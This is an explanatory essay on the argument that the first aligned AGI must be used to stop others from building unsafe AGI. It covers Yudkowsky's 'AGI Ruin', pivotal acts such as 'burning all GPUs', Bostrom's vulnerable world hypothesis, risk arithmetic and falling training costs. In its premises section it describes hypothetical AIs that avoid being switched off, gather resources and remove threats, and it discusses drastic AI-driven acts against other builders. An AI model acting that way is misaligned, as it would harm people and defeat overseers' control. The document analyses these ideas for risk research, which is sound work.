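# The proliferation argument that aligned AI must be used to stop unsafe AGI development

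## What the argument says and the ideas it rests on

The proliferation argument concerns the risks that follow once someone can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. According to the argument, as costs fall and knowledge spreads, more and more companies, governments and private groups will become able to build AGI too, and sooner or later one of them will build a system it cannot control, with irreversible results. The conclusion is that whoever first has an AGI that does what its makers want must use it to stop everyone else from developing unsafe AGI.

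The best-known statement of the argument is in *AGI Ruin*, an essay Eliezer Yudkowsky posted on the online forum LessWrong on 5 June 2022. Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California.

An AI is *aligned* if it reliably pursues what its developers or users intend, and *unaligned* if it pursues something else. Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AGI that carries out its task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, because he thinks current methods don't meet even that standard. In his essay, a *pivotal act* is an action that prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world. Carrying out such an act would usually require a powerful aligned AI.

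### The premises

Yudkowsky does not lay the argument out step by step. Put in order, with the parts he takes for granted filled in, it has seven premises:

1. AGI becomes buildable: at least one actor acquires the means to make it.
2. From then on, the cost of building AGI and the knowledge it takes keep falling.
3. So the number of actors able to build AGI grows.
4. At least one of those actors would build it unsafely, and so produce an unaligned system.
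5. One unaligned AGI can cause a catastrophe that is worldwide and irreversible.
6. Nothing short of active prevention stops this.
7. Only a powerful aligned AI can do the preventing.

The conclusion is that the first actor to have an aligned AGI must use it to stop other actors from developing unsafe AGI while there are still few such actors.

Premise 5 depends on two older ideas that Yudkowsky expects his readers to know. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that a system's intelligence and its ultimate goals can vary independently, so a very capable AI need not have humane goals. Instrumental convergence is the claim that systems with many different ultimate goals would have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as gathering resources, avoiding being switched off, and removing threats. Together, these ideas are meant to explain how a system could be lethal without anybody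 wanting it to be. An AI with an odd, harmless-sounding goal would still have a use for the resources people depend on, and a reason to stop people from interfering.

### Points 4 to 7 of "AGI Ruin"

The essay is a numbered list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, and most of it is about how hard alignment is. Points 4 to 7 are meant to rule out easier problems that someone might hope to solve instead, such as not building AGI or building only a weak one.

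In point 4, Yudkowsky gives two reasons why deciding not to build AGI would fail. Graphics processing units, the chips on which developers train AI systems, are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He therefore forecasts that two years after the leading actor has the capability to destroy the world, five other actors will have it too. Weaker actors, each with a smaller share of the world's computing power, will follow. He doesn't explain how he arrived at the two figures, and they are probably best read as a rough indication of the pace. In the next three points, he gives the time before somebody else destroys the world variously as six months, a year and three years.

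In the same point, Yudkowsky argues that if every powerful actor held back in unison, this would delay the deadline but not remove it, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely across the whole Earth. Both would have to stop because better chips make known methods affordable to more people, and better methods make existing chips sufficient. He adds that in 2022 even this shared restraint was missing, since the leaders of some large and well-equipped laboratories openly scorned talk of AGI safety. His example is Facebook AI Research, Meta's laboratory, which also serves as the example of a careless follower in the points after this one.

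The deadline matters to him chiefly in combination with another difficulty. He argues in point 3 of the essay that developers must get alignment right on the first try at a dangerous level of capability, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. He thinks that either the time limit or the single try would be a terrible problem alone, and that people face both.

Point 5 is about building a system that is safe because it is weak. Yudkowsky remarks that a sponge is very safe in this sense, but a sponge does nothing to stop a second laboratory from catching up six months later and building a dangerous system. The safety of one's own system therefore offers no protection unless that system also changes what other people can do. Much of the argument's force comes from requiring a careful developer to consider not only whether their own system is safe, but also what happens when the next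 developer is less careful.

Yudkowsky concludes in point 6 that while only one or a few actors have AGI, they must carry out a pivotal act, and that they need a system strong enough to do it. His usual example is to "burn all GPUs", using tiny self-directed machines that seek out the chips. He says he does not advocate this. Every pivotal act he knows of is outside what people will discuss in public, so he picked an example that he could disown and that slightly overstates the power required. He uses it to test proposals for making AI safe, asking whether each could be used to align a system able to shut down all the GPUs in the world. He thinks many proposals fail immediately, either because the system would be too weak or because the method would stop working on a system that strong.

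Yudkowsky argues in point 7 that no act is both modest enough for a safe, weak AI to perform and large enough to stop every other AGI project: "There are no pivotal weak acts." His reasoning is roughly that if people could work out for themselves how to stop all the other projects, they could do it now, without AI. They cannot, because the other projects do not want to be stopped and are about as clever and well equipped as they are. They would therefore need a system that finds ways of acting they could not have found themselves. Such a system would not be weak enough to be safe, so avoiding disaster would depend on its alignment. As an example of an act that falls short, Yudkowsky imagines setting a language model loose on Twitter to improve public debate with well-informed arguments. This might be pleasant to have, but it would not stop a careless laboratory from going ahead.

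The first aligned system must be powerful enough to stop the other builders, and a mistake in aligning a system that powerful would be fatal. *Summary of "AGI Ruin"*, a shorter restatement for general readers, illustrates this with an example from medicine: a system clever enough to invent a cure for cancer might also be clever enough to invent a means of human extinction, just as people invented both chemotherapy and nuclear bombs. A commenter urged the writer of the restatement to drop its passage on pivotal acts as wildly unsuitable for executives and generals. The writer kept the passage because it was a key part of the original, but removed the example of burning GPUs and described a pivotal act more blandly, as an action that is hard to carry out and greatly reduces the risk to humanity's existence.

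### Earlier versions

Most of the argument's ideas predate 2022. One began as Yudkowsky's parody of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In the parody, which was circulating by 2015 at the latest, "the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world" drops by one point every eighteen months. It covers only the claim that the ability to destroy the world spreads to more people. It is about dangerous technology in general, and it does not distinguish people who want to destroy the world from people who might do so by accident.

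Yudkowsky (2008) gave a fuller version of the argument in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He argued that the more computing power builders have, the less they need to understand about intelligence in order to produce it. Natural selection is the extreme case, since it produced intelligence through vast amounts of trial and error with no understanding at all. But he saw no obvious reason why more computing power would help anyone make AI "Friendly", his word at the time for roughly what people now call aligned. Cheaper hardware therefore makes it more likely that someone will succeed at building AI but fail to make it safe. He also contrasted AI with nuclear weapons. Governments can try to control plutonium and enriched uranium, but the raw material of AI was already in wristwatches and dishwashers, and only missing knowledge kept people from building dangerous AI. He could imagine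 rules governing a small number of extremely expensive supercomputers, but he expected laptops to eventually have the same computing power.

The chapter also sorts strategies by how many people must cooperate. Some need everyone, some need a majority, and some, which he called local, need only one capable group. Giving up a technology altogether tends to need everyone, which he regarded as impossible. He then described a world in which a single AI could destroy humanity despite any protective AIs, and no AI could stop researchers from building one system after another. In that world, he wrote, people would be doomed, just as someone who keeps dealing from a pack of cards must eventually deal the ace of clubs. AIs that deliberately limited their own abilities would not help if they could neither defeat unlimited AIs nor prevent them from being built, a point he made again in 2022 with the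 example of the sponge.

Yudkowsky thought that combination of abilities unlikely because he expected a *first-mover effect*, in which the first AI to pass some threshold, such as the ability to keep improving itself, settles the outcome for everybody. If that AI is friendly, it can prevent hostile ones from arising, so somebody has to get it right only once, in one place, before anyone else builds to a lower standard. The early version of the argument differs from the later one in this reasoning, which depended on his expectation of sharp jumps in intelligence. Without such jumps, he thought it should be possible to switch to the more ordinary aim of making most AIs friendly.

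*What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?*, a LessWrong post from about 2010 ("foom" is slang for very rapid self-improvement), suggests a "shield AI" that would mainly hunt down and destroy other AIs that were growing too powerful too quickly. The post does not require the shield AI to be provably friendly, because even without that proof it might be less risky than leaving matters to irresponsible people who tinker with self-improving programs.

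The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the possibility of such dominance a more academic form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He called a lead large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage", and a world order with one decision-making agency at the top a "singleton". Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports his comparison with the United States after the Second World War, which had an enormous military lead and did not use it to take control of the world. Bostrom contends that many of the things that hold people back from exploiting such a lead would not hold back an artificial system. People are wary, for instance, of staking everything they have on an even chance of doubling it. His concern there is an AI that takes control on its own account, whereas the proliferation argument has people direct an aligned AI to a limited end. But both need a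 lead that can shut out every rival. (Bostrom's later "vulnerable world hypothesis" extends the worry about spreading ability to any sufficiently destructive technology.)

*"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* traces the term "pivotal act" to a 2015 entry on Arbital, a reference website where Yudkowsky wrote about alignment. The original definition, any action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later, was much broader than the one in "AGI Ruin". The term spread only after MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021, and many people then picked it up from context without reading the definition. This explains some of the confusion in later debates, where the term can mean either any decisive improvement in humanity's prospects or disabling other people's computers.

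Yudkowsky had also expressed doubts about legal restraint by then. In a 2016 interview with the science journalist John Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he said that even if he could decree laws, he did not see how any reasonable one could delay AI for very long "on a planet where computers are already ubiquitous" without magical powers or an unshakeable regime.

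The argument became MIRI's strategy in December 2017, when it explained in a fundraising appeal how it thought humanity could reach a good future (MIRI 2017). MIRI reasoned backwards from that goal. To make good long-run decisions, humanity needs a stable period without time pressure, and before that, an end to the "acute risk period" in which AGI might cause a catastrophe at any time. Ending that period requires some risk-mitigating technology, and the most likely way to get one soon enough is to have AGI systems develop it by automating a small set of concrete scientific and engineering tasks. This calls for a "minimal aligned AGI", one with the fewest capabilities needed for those tasks, because MIRI expected every added capability to make alignment harder.

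The earliest step in the chain is a project with tight security, a trustworthy command, and enough of a technological lead to spend substantial time on safety. MIRI did not believe that any such project existed. It also acknowledged in a footnote that there were other paths to a good outcome, which were less probable but still deserved some of the world's effort. Premise 7 is therefore firmer in the 2022 essay than in the 2017 plan.

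### What kind of claim each premise makes

The seven premises need different tests because some are factual claims or forecasts, some are inferences from the others, and some are judgements about strategy.

The premise that AGI becomes buildable is a forecast about technology. The premise that cost and required knowledge keep falling is also empirical, and it is the easiest to measure because there are records of the price of computation, the efficiency of training methods and the time followers take to match a leader. The claim that one unaligned AGI could cause an irreversible catastrophe is empirical too, but nobody can test it directly, so its support has to come from theory, such as the two ideas about goals described above, and from the behaviour of weaker systems.

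The argument infers from falling costs that the number of able actors will grow. This holds only if no new barrier, such as secrecy or controls on chip sales, rises as fast as the costs fall. The premise that at least one actor would build unsafely is also partly an inference, since a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe builder. But it also rests on a factual claim that builders vary in how careful they are and won't all copy a safe method once somebody has found it. In 2008 Yudkowsky himself described a world in which researchers did learn from each other's successes in this way, though only for the case where a single defector could not do global damage.

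The last two premises are about strategy. One is that nothing short of active prevention would be enough. Whether that is true depends on how governments and companies respond to one another, and therefore on what treaties, threats and defences can achieve. The other is that only an aligned AI could do the preventing, which has to be judged against other means of prevention. People close to the argument have since disagreed about this premise. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* accepts the need for a large change of course but objects to getting all of it from one act by one agent. By the time of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), the leading answer at MIRI was worldwide coordination to prevent powerful AGI.

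None of the seven premises contains the "must" that appears in the conclusion. Getting from "only this would prevent the catastrophe" to "the first actor must do it" requires the value judgement that the harm and risk of the pivotal act, including the risk that the AI is not aligned after all, are smaller than those of leaving the other builders alone.

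## Why more builders could mean more risk

One step in the proliferation argument is that as the number of builders grows, one of them will eventually cause a disaster. Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gives the most general account of this step, covering dangerous technology of every kind. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do moderate harm or mix harm with benefit. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

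In Bostrom's main example, "easy nukes", the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers that a bomb needs only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Szilard cannot persuade colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. If the government bans nuclear physics, some of the idle physicists work out why, as do scientists abroad. Confiscating all the glass and batteries would take too long. Before long, hundreds of people have each destroyed a city, out of hatred, for ransom, under a delusion or just to see what would happen. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities, do without electricity, and live under constant surveillance.

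Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. First, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose. Second, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where countries' vital security is at stake. Third, people's motives vary widely. Many actors pursue money, power or status, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

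He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to identify harms bad enough to justify drastic changes in policing and government. Even so, 15% is more than double the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza together. The catastrophe in the proliferation argument is worse because it is irreversible.

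### Which kind of vulnerability AGI would be

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

- Type-1, "easy nukes": mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely.
- Type-2a, "safe first strike": powerful actors, usually states, are able to devastate civilisation and have incentives to do it.
- Type-2b, "worse global warming": a great many actors have incentives to do slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation.
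- Type-0, "surprising strangelets": a technology carries a hidden risk, and people who mean no harm set it off. The name refers to an imagined physics experiment that converts the whole planet into an exotic form of matter.

An unaligned AGI that many groups could build spreads in the same way as easy nukes. It need not be nearly as easy to make, because under Bostrom's test a more destructive technology can be harder to make and still qualify. He compares two projects that each take five semi-skilled people a year. If the project produces one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, but if it produces a germ that kills billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years. If one unaligned AGI is enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe, a technology that a few dozen companies could build might already meet the test.

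AGI fits the easy-nukes type poorly on motive. Easy nukes are dangerous because some people want to use them, whereas the builder of an unaligned AGI wants a product, a profit or an advantage over a rival, and would be as horrified as anyone by the result. The hidden-risk type seems closer, since Bostrom describes it as the limiting case of easy nukes, where no ill-intentioned people are needed. But he reserves that type for bad luck, where even well-coordinated actors would have gone ahead because they expected the benefits to outweigh the harms. AGI developers have heard the warnings, and some might gladly wait if everyone else did.

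Bostrom classifies a race to superintelligence as a problem of powerful actors' incentives. A leading developer may have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take greater risks. This account fits a handful of rivals better than it fits the fiftieth builder, who may feel no pressure from anyone and simply make a mistake.

The proliferation argument therefore needs a scenario in which the technology spreads as easy nukes would, but the harm comes from accidents rather than malice. This makes the danger more likely, because a builder needs only ordinary overconfidence to be dangerous, not one-in-a-million fanaticism. It also makes the danger easier to reduce, because a builder who dreads the outcome has a reason to adopt a safer method once somebody finds one. Bostrom comes close to the argument's central worry when he discusses technologies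 with hidden risks. He writes that caution in the first actor to obtain such a technology helps only if a rush of incautious actors does not follow, or if something else has stabilised the world by then.

### The arithmetic

Suppose each of *n* builders has the same chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, and that their fates are independent. Each builder avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one fails is

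1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

At 5% each, five builders produce a total risk of about 23% and twenty produce about 64%. For any fixed *p* above zero the total approaches certainty as *n* grows, a point Bostrom makes in a note about any action that several people could take on their own initiative. How fast it approaches depends heavily on *p*:

| Chance per builder | 1 builder | 5 builders | 20 builders | 100 builders |
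|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |

The 5% is only an illustration. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic paper about when countries would choose to pause, puts the overall chance of catastrophe from superintelligence at 15%, based on surveys of experts. If that risk came from five equal and independent builders, each would carry a risk of about 3%. With twenty builders, each would carry less than 1%. Multiplying an overall estimate by the number of builders therefore counts the same risk twice.

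Independence is the assumption most likely to be wrong. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models countries' secret attempts to build a bomb as independent random events, but notes that real decisions to seek nuclear weapons are not independent. AGI builders would probably have even more in common, including published methods, tools, and perhaps the same starting model. In the extreme case, where all twenty builders use one method with a 5% chance of being fatally flawed, the total risk is 5% regardless of the number of builders.

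If each of twenty builders has a 5% risk, and half of that risk comes from a flaw common to all of them, their combined risk is about 42%, compared with 64% if their risks are fully independent. However, the proliferation argument starts from a first builder who has already succeeded, and that success is evidence about the others. With full independence, the remaining nineteen still have a combined risk of 62%. If half of each builder's risk comes from the common flaw, the first success rules out that flaw, and the combined risk of the other nineteen is 39%. If every builder used exactly the same method with exactly the same result, the others would succeed too, and there would be nothing for a pivotal act to prevent. The argument therefore depends on the mistakes that later builders would make independently, such as ignoring a safe method or applying it badly.

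The chance *p* may also fall over time. If each new builder were half as likely to fail as the one before, starting from 5%, the chance that at least one fails would never reach 10%, even with infinitely many builders. But if the second builder's risk were half of 5%, the third's a third of 5%, the fourth's a quarter, and so on, the total would still approach certainty, although it would take more than half a million builders to reach 50%. The total stays short of certainty only if the individual risks add up to a finite sum, and falling risk alone doesn't guarantee that.

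The average risk per builder can also understate the total risk. If nineteen builders each have a 1% risk and one has a 50% risk, the average is about 3.5%. Twenty builders at that average would produce a total risk of about 50%, but this group produces 59%. Most of that comes from the one reckless builder, so improving the typical builder's methods would do little to reduce it.

The number of builders can also change *p*, which the formula doesn't account for. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that the spread of systems able to help with AI research raises the risk of losing control because a larger group finds it harder to agree on a pause. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) adds that slower spread gives developers time to establish safety practices before many others reach the frontier. It also acknowledges that spread could reduce some risks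 by strengthening defences against misuse and making power less concentrated. More builders also make more attempts to find a safe method, which helps if whoever finds one shares it and the others use it.

Finally, *n* may level off because of cost, regulation or lack of interest. This limits the total risk only if each builder takes the gamble once, and a company that trains a more capable system every year takes it every year.

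### How long a civilisation would last

To deal with repeated gambles, the model needs a rate of risk over time. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, built one to estimate how long civilisations survive once many of their members can end them. He was thinking mainly of engineered germs, and partly of why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. The model has two quantities. *E* is the number of entities, whether individuals, groups or states, that control a means of ending civilisation. *P* is the chance per year that any one of them triggers it. If the entities act independently and the first trigger is always fatal, the chance of surviving *y* years is

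C(y) = (1 − *P*)^(*E*·*y*).

This is the same formula as the one for builders, with years of exposure replacing the number of builders. When *P* is small, the median survival time is about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years, so doubling the number of holders halves the median survival time.

Sotos puts *E* at about 2 today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. For the median survival time of civilisation to reach 1,000 years, each leader's yearly chance of ending it must be below 0.035%. To see how high *E* could go, he counted the people who published on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015 in PubMed, an index of biomedical research. He found about 1.6 million author names, roughly 180,000 of them on five or more papers. If a few new discoveries enabled 10,000 people to end civilisation, each with a yearly chance of one in ten million of doing so, the cumulative risk would reach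 1% in about ten years and the median survival time would be about 700 years. If *E* grows by 1% a year, a median of 600 years falls to about 190.

The model fits unaligned AGI better than Bostrom's types do, because *P* covers every reason for a disaster, including incompetence and designs that do not fail safely. If ten AGI builders each had a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster (both numbers are invented for illustration), the median time to disaster would be about seven years. To raise the median to 1,000 years, each builder's yearly chance would have to be below about one in 14,000.

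The weak point is *P*, which Sotos assumes rather than measures. He also uses a count of authors to estimate how many people could exploit a weapon nobody has yet described. His forecast that humanity's median survival time is decades to centuries therefore deserves little weight. The model leaves out near misses, which might frighten people into taking more care. It does account for defences, because *E* counts only those whose means of destruction would work, and a good defence reduces that number. The relation between *E* and *P* still holds. If ten times as many actors hold the technology, each must become ten times safer to keep the expected lifetime the same.

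### Doubts about the hypothesis

Some critics of Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis attack a stronger claim than he makes. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, he says, civilisation isn't doomed, because much stronger preventive policing and global governance could stabilise most vulnerabilities. He offers this as one reason for building such powers but does not decide whether they would be desirable overall. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that it treats Bostrom as an advocate of measures he only analyses. Bostrom also does not claim that AGI is a black ball, so someone who accepts his hypothesis still needs separate evidence for that before accepting the proliferation argument.

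The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) had yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do ever more damage with guns, germs, planes or computers, though many people in technology believe they can. He cites the writer Kevin Kelly, who said in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago, and the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage small actors do. Sandberg found that an assault rifle and a nuclear weapon score about the same per dollar on an index of lethality, and that the heavier weapons need large support teams.

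This is a good reason to distrust a vague sense that everything is getting more dangerous. It is a weaker reason to doubt the hypothesis itself, which concerns technologies nobody has invented yet. Nobody could have foreseen the hydrogen bomb from a record of deaths compiled in 1940. For AGI, the records of falling costs are more relevant, and they can show a trend before anyone is harmed.

Hanson also objects to the remedy because he fears that policy designed around extreme and unlikely scenarios will turn out badly. For every extreme scenario that would justify more governance, someone could construct another that would justify less, and it is hard to weigh one against the other. Bostrom acknowledges that stronger governance could entrench a despot or leave the world with a single point of failure, but he says almost nothing about how likely that is. His main reply is that a surveillance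 system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might leave only days, so waiting for clear evidence could mean waiting too long. This is a reason to prepare early, but it doesn't show that the preparations would be safer than the threat, and the case for a pivotal act likewise doesn't show that the act would be safer.

The physicist Michael Nielsen takes the hypothesis more seriously. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), he describes "recipes for ruin", which are simple, easily executed and nearly ungovernable ways to cause worldwide catastrophe. He also proposes a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", that such recipes are extremely unlikely ever to appear. He doesn't think either hypothesis can be tested in the usual way, because both concern all possible future technologies, and the most direct way to refute the friendly one would be to invent something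 that kills everyone.

Nielsen thinks knowledge can make vulnerability more or less plausible. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen fire. But a little oxygen and an intense spark might ignite the sand, and since magnesium burns even in carbon dioxide, the fire could spread across the planet. The inhabitants would have to understand chemistry to recognize the danger, and that same understanding would make it easy for them to start the fire. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry. The example shows that when people have gone a long time without disaster, the reason may be that they don't know how to cause one, rather than that they are safe.

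In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) prefers to ask to what degree the world is vulnerable, and he describes superintelligence as itself a kind of recipe for ruin, with loss of control as one special case. His earlier *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) argues that aligning individual systems gives unstable protection because other parties can remove the safeguards or build systems without them, which supports the worry about later builders. But Nielsen also points out that whether a recipe is ruinous depends on its surroundings as well as on physics. A germ causes a pandemic only if people's immune systems cannot cope with it, and fire is far less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials and a fire brigade. On that view, *p* depends partly on the world into which a builder releases an AGI, so the same system could be fatal in one decade and containable in another.

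## Why the cost of building a given AI system falls

How many developers build AGI depends largely on what it costs. Nobody knows what the first AGI will cost, but with existing systems, the cost of matching a given level of ability has fallen quickly once somebody has reached it. Chip makers sell more computation per dollar every year. Researchers find algorithms and training data that produce the same performance with less computation. Later developers can also learn from or modify models that others have already paid to train.

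### Access and performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat cheaper chips and better algorithms as two stages of one conversion. Money buys training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model, and algorithms turn that compute into performance. If *i* is the investment, *f*ₕ converts money into compute and *f*ₐ converts compute into performance, then performance is

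*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

Both conversions improve over time. A given level of performance therefore costs less to reach, which Pilz and colleagues call the *access effect*, and a given investment buys better performance, which they call the *performance effect*. Training a program to classify images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

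In one thought experiment, a large company, a smaller firm and an individual each have a constant budget, and a capability appears once performance passes some threshold. The large company gets there first. As efficiency improves, the firm follows, and eventually the individual does too. By then, the same improvements have let the large company reach capabilities that neither of the others can afford. In practice, leading companies also increase their budgets and keep some of their algorithms secret. OpenAI described the design and training of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. The leaders' advantage shrinks mainly where performance has a ceiling, as in reading handwritten digits, where programs passed 99% accuracy two decades ago.

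The access effect matters more for the proliferation argument. If an unaligned AGI can cause a worldwide catastrophe at some fixed level of capability, anyone who builds one at that level is dangerous, even when the leader is far ahead. The lead helps only if the leader can use it to contain later systems.

### The cost formula

If efficiency improves at a steady rate, the cost of a fixed capability after *t* years is

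C(t) = C₀/(*a*·*h*)^*t*.

C₀ is the original cost, *a* is the yearly gain from algorithms and data, and *h* is the yearly gain in computation per dollar. When *a* is 3, a developer needs a third as much computation each year as the year before to reach the same performance. Pilz and colleagues report that computation per dollar on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, so *h* is about 1.4.

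At these rates, the cost falls by a factor of 4.2 a year, so a system that costs $1 billion today would cost $1 million after ln(1,000)/ln(4.2), or about 4.8 years. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, repeats a similar forecast of a thousandfold fall in five years, and calculates that in 2029 a model equal to the best of 2024 would cost about as much to train as a family car. If the first AGI costs $100 billion instead of $1 billion, the cost would take only 3.2 years longer to reach $1 million.

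More recent prices suggest a somewhat higher *h*. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), Hans Gundlach of MIT compares the rental price and peak speed of a Google chip from 2019 with those of an Nvidia chip in 2024. A dollar bought about 11 times as much computation after five years, which is growth of about 1.6 times a year. Part of the gain may come from chips that calculate with less precise numbers, which Pilz and colleagues count in addition to the two-year doubling. Raising *h* to 1.6 shortens the time in the example from 4.8 years to 4.4, but the uncertainty about *a* is far larger.

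### Estimates of progress in algorithms and data

Developers rarely disclose how much compute they used, and most tests of ability soon become too easy to distinguish good models from better ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) addressed the second problem in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by placing 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of ability. They then used families of models that Meta had trained with one recipe at several sizes to estimate how much additional compute alone raises the score. They attributed the remaining improvement among the leading models to better algorithms and data. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 6 each year. However, the estimate depends heavily on which of Meta's three model families sets the baseline, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

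In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI trends, reviews the available estimates. His best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The guess includes post-training, the later stages of training that turn a raw language model into an assistant or a reasoning system. He adds that his guess could easily change.

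Both estimates draw mainly on models at or near the frontier. In *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, Aaron Scher (2025) measures how fast the least compute needed to reach a given score falls after a model first reaches it, which is closer to the *a* in the formula. For models released between 2023 and 2025, the median across score levels is a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average is about 60. Estimates for individual score levels range from 2 to 30,000 because each trend line runs through only a handful of models. Scher's forecast is more cautious, at 20 a year with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

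Controlled experiments give a much lower rate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using the public recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. At their largest scale, better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better model recipes for a 3.7-fold gain. Moving from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 improved efficiency 1.57-fold per year.

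The table puts these estimates into the formula, with *h* set to 1.4. The ranges for Epoch AI and Scher are 80% intervals, while the range for Ho and colleagues covers the different model families and the range for Patel and Han reflects only statistical error.

| Estimate | *a* (range) | Years from $1 billion to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | 3 | 4.8 |
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57 (1.49–1.65) | 8.8 (8.3–9.4) |
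| Ho and colleagues | 6 (1–50) | 3.2 (1.6–20.5) |
| Epoch AI | 10 (2–50) | 2.6 (1.6–6.7) |
| Scher | 20 (2–200) | 2.1 (1.2–6.7) |

The central estimates from large models cut the wait from 4.8 years to between 2.1 and 3.2, while the small-scale experiments nearly double it.

### What it costs to retrain GPT-2

Training GPT-2 in 2019 took OpenAI a week and cost about $43,000. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, maintains *nanochat*, a free program for training small language models, along with a public contest to match GPT-2 in the shortest time. An entry must beat GPT-2's average score on a set of 22 tests, using one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, which rents for about $24 an hour.

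In January 2026 Karpathy trained a model to match GPT-2 in three hours for $73, and Willison (2026) quotes his calculation that the cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. By March it took two hours and cost $48, mostly because a contributor had switched to better training text. Apidog's *Train your own ChatGPT* gives a later record of 1.65 hours, which would cost about $40 at the same hourly price. The cost of training a model to GPT-2's level has therefore fallen about a thousandfold in seven years, more slowly than in the illustration, where the same reduction takes less than five.

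Gundlach estimated where the savings came from, using an earlier reproduction by Karpathy that cost $672 in 2024. Cheaper hardware accounts for roughly a tenfold reduction. Using better text and making fewer passes over it cut the cost by about another factor of three, and keeping the chips busier probably accounts for the remaining factor of two or so. He warns that some of the inputs could be wrong by a factor of four. Still, cheaper chips seem to have lowered the cost more than better algorithms did in this case.

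Gundlach also examined a related contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which entrants train a model of fixed size on fixed data until it predicts text to a set standard. From the contest's results, he estimates a gain of about 1.6 a year from algorithms alone, though some of the tricks probably work only on models of that size. AI systems have begun to help lower the cost of AI, in this contest among other places. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that AI agents had earned credit for four recent records by April 2026.

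### Whether small builders get the same gains

The low rates for small models raise an objection to the whole calculation. Algorithms may have improved quickly only for developers who could afford enormous amounts of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period and found a combined gain of less than 10-fold. Adding published estimates for changes they could not test brought the total to less than 100-fold.

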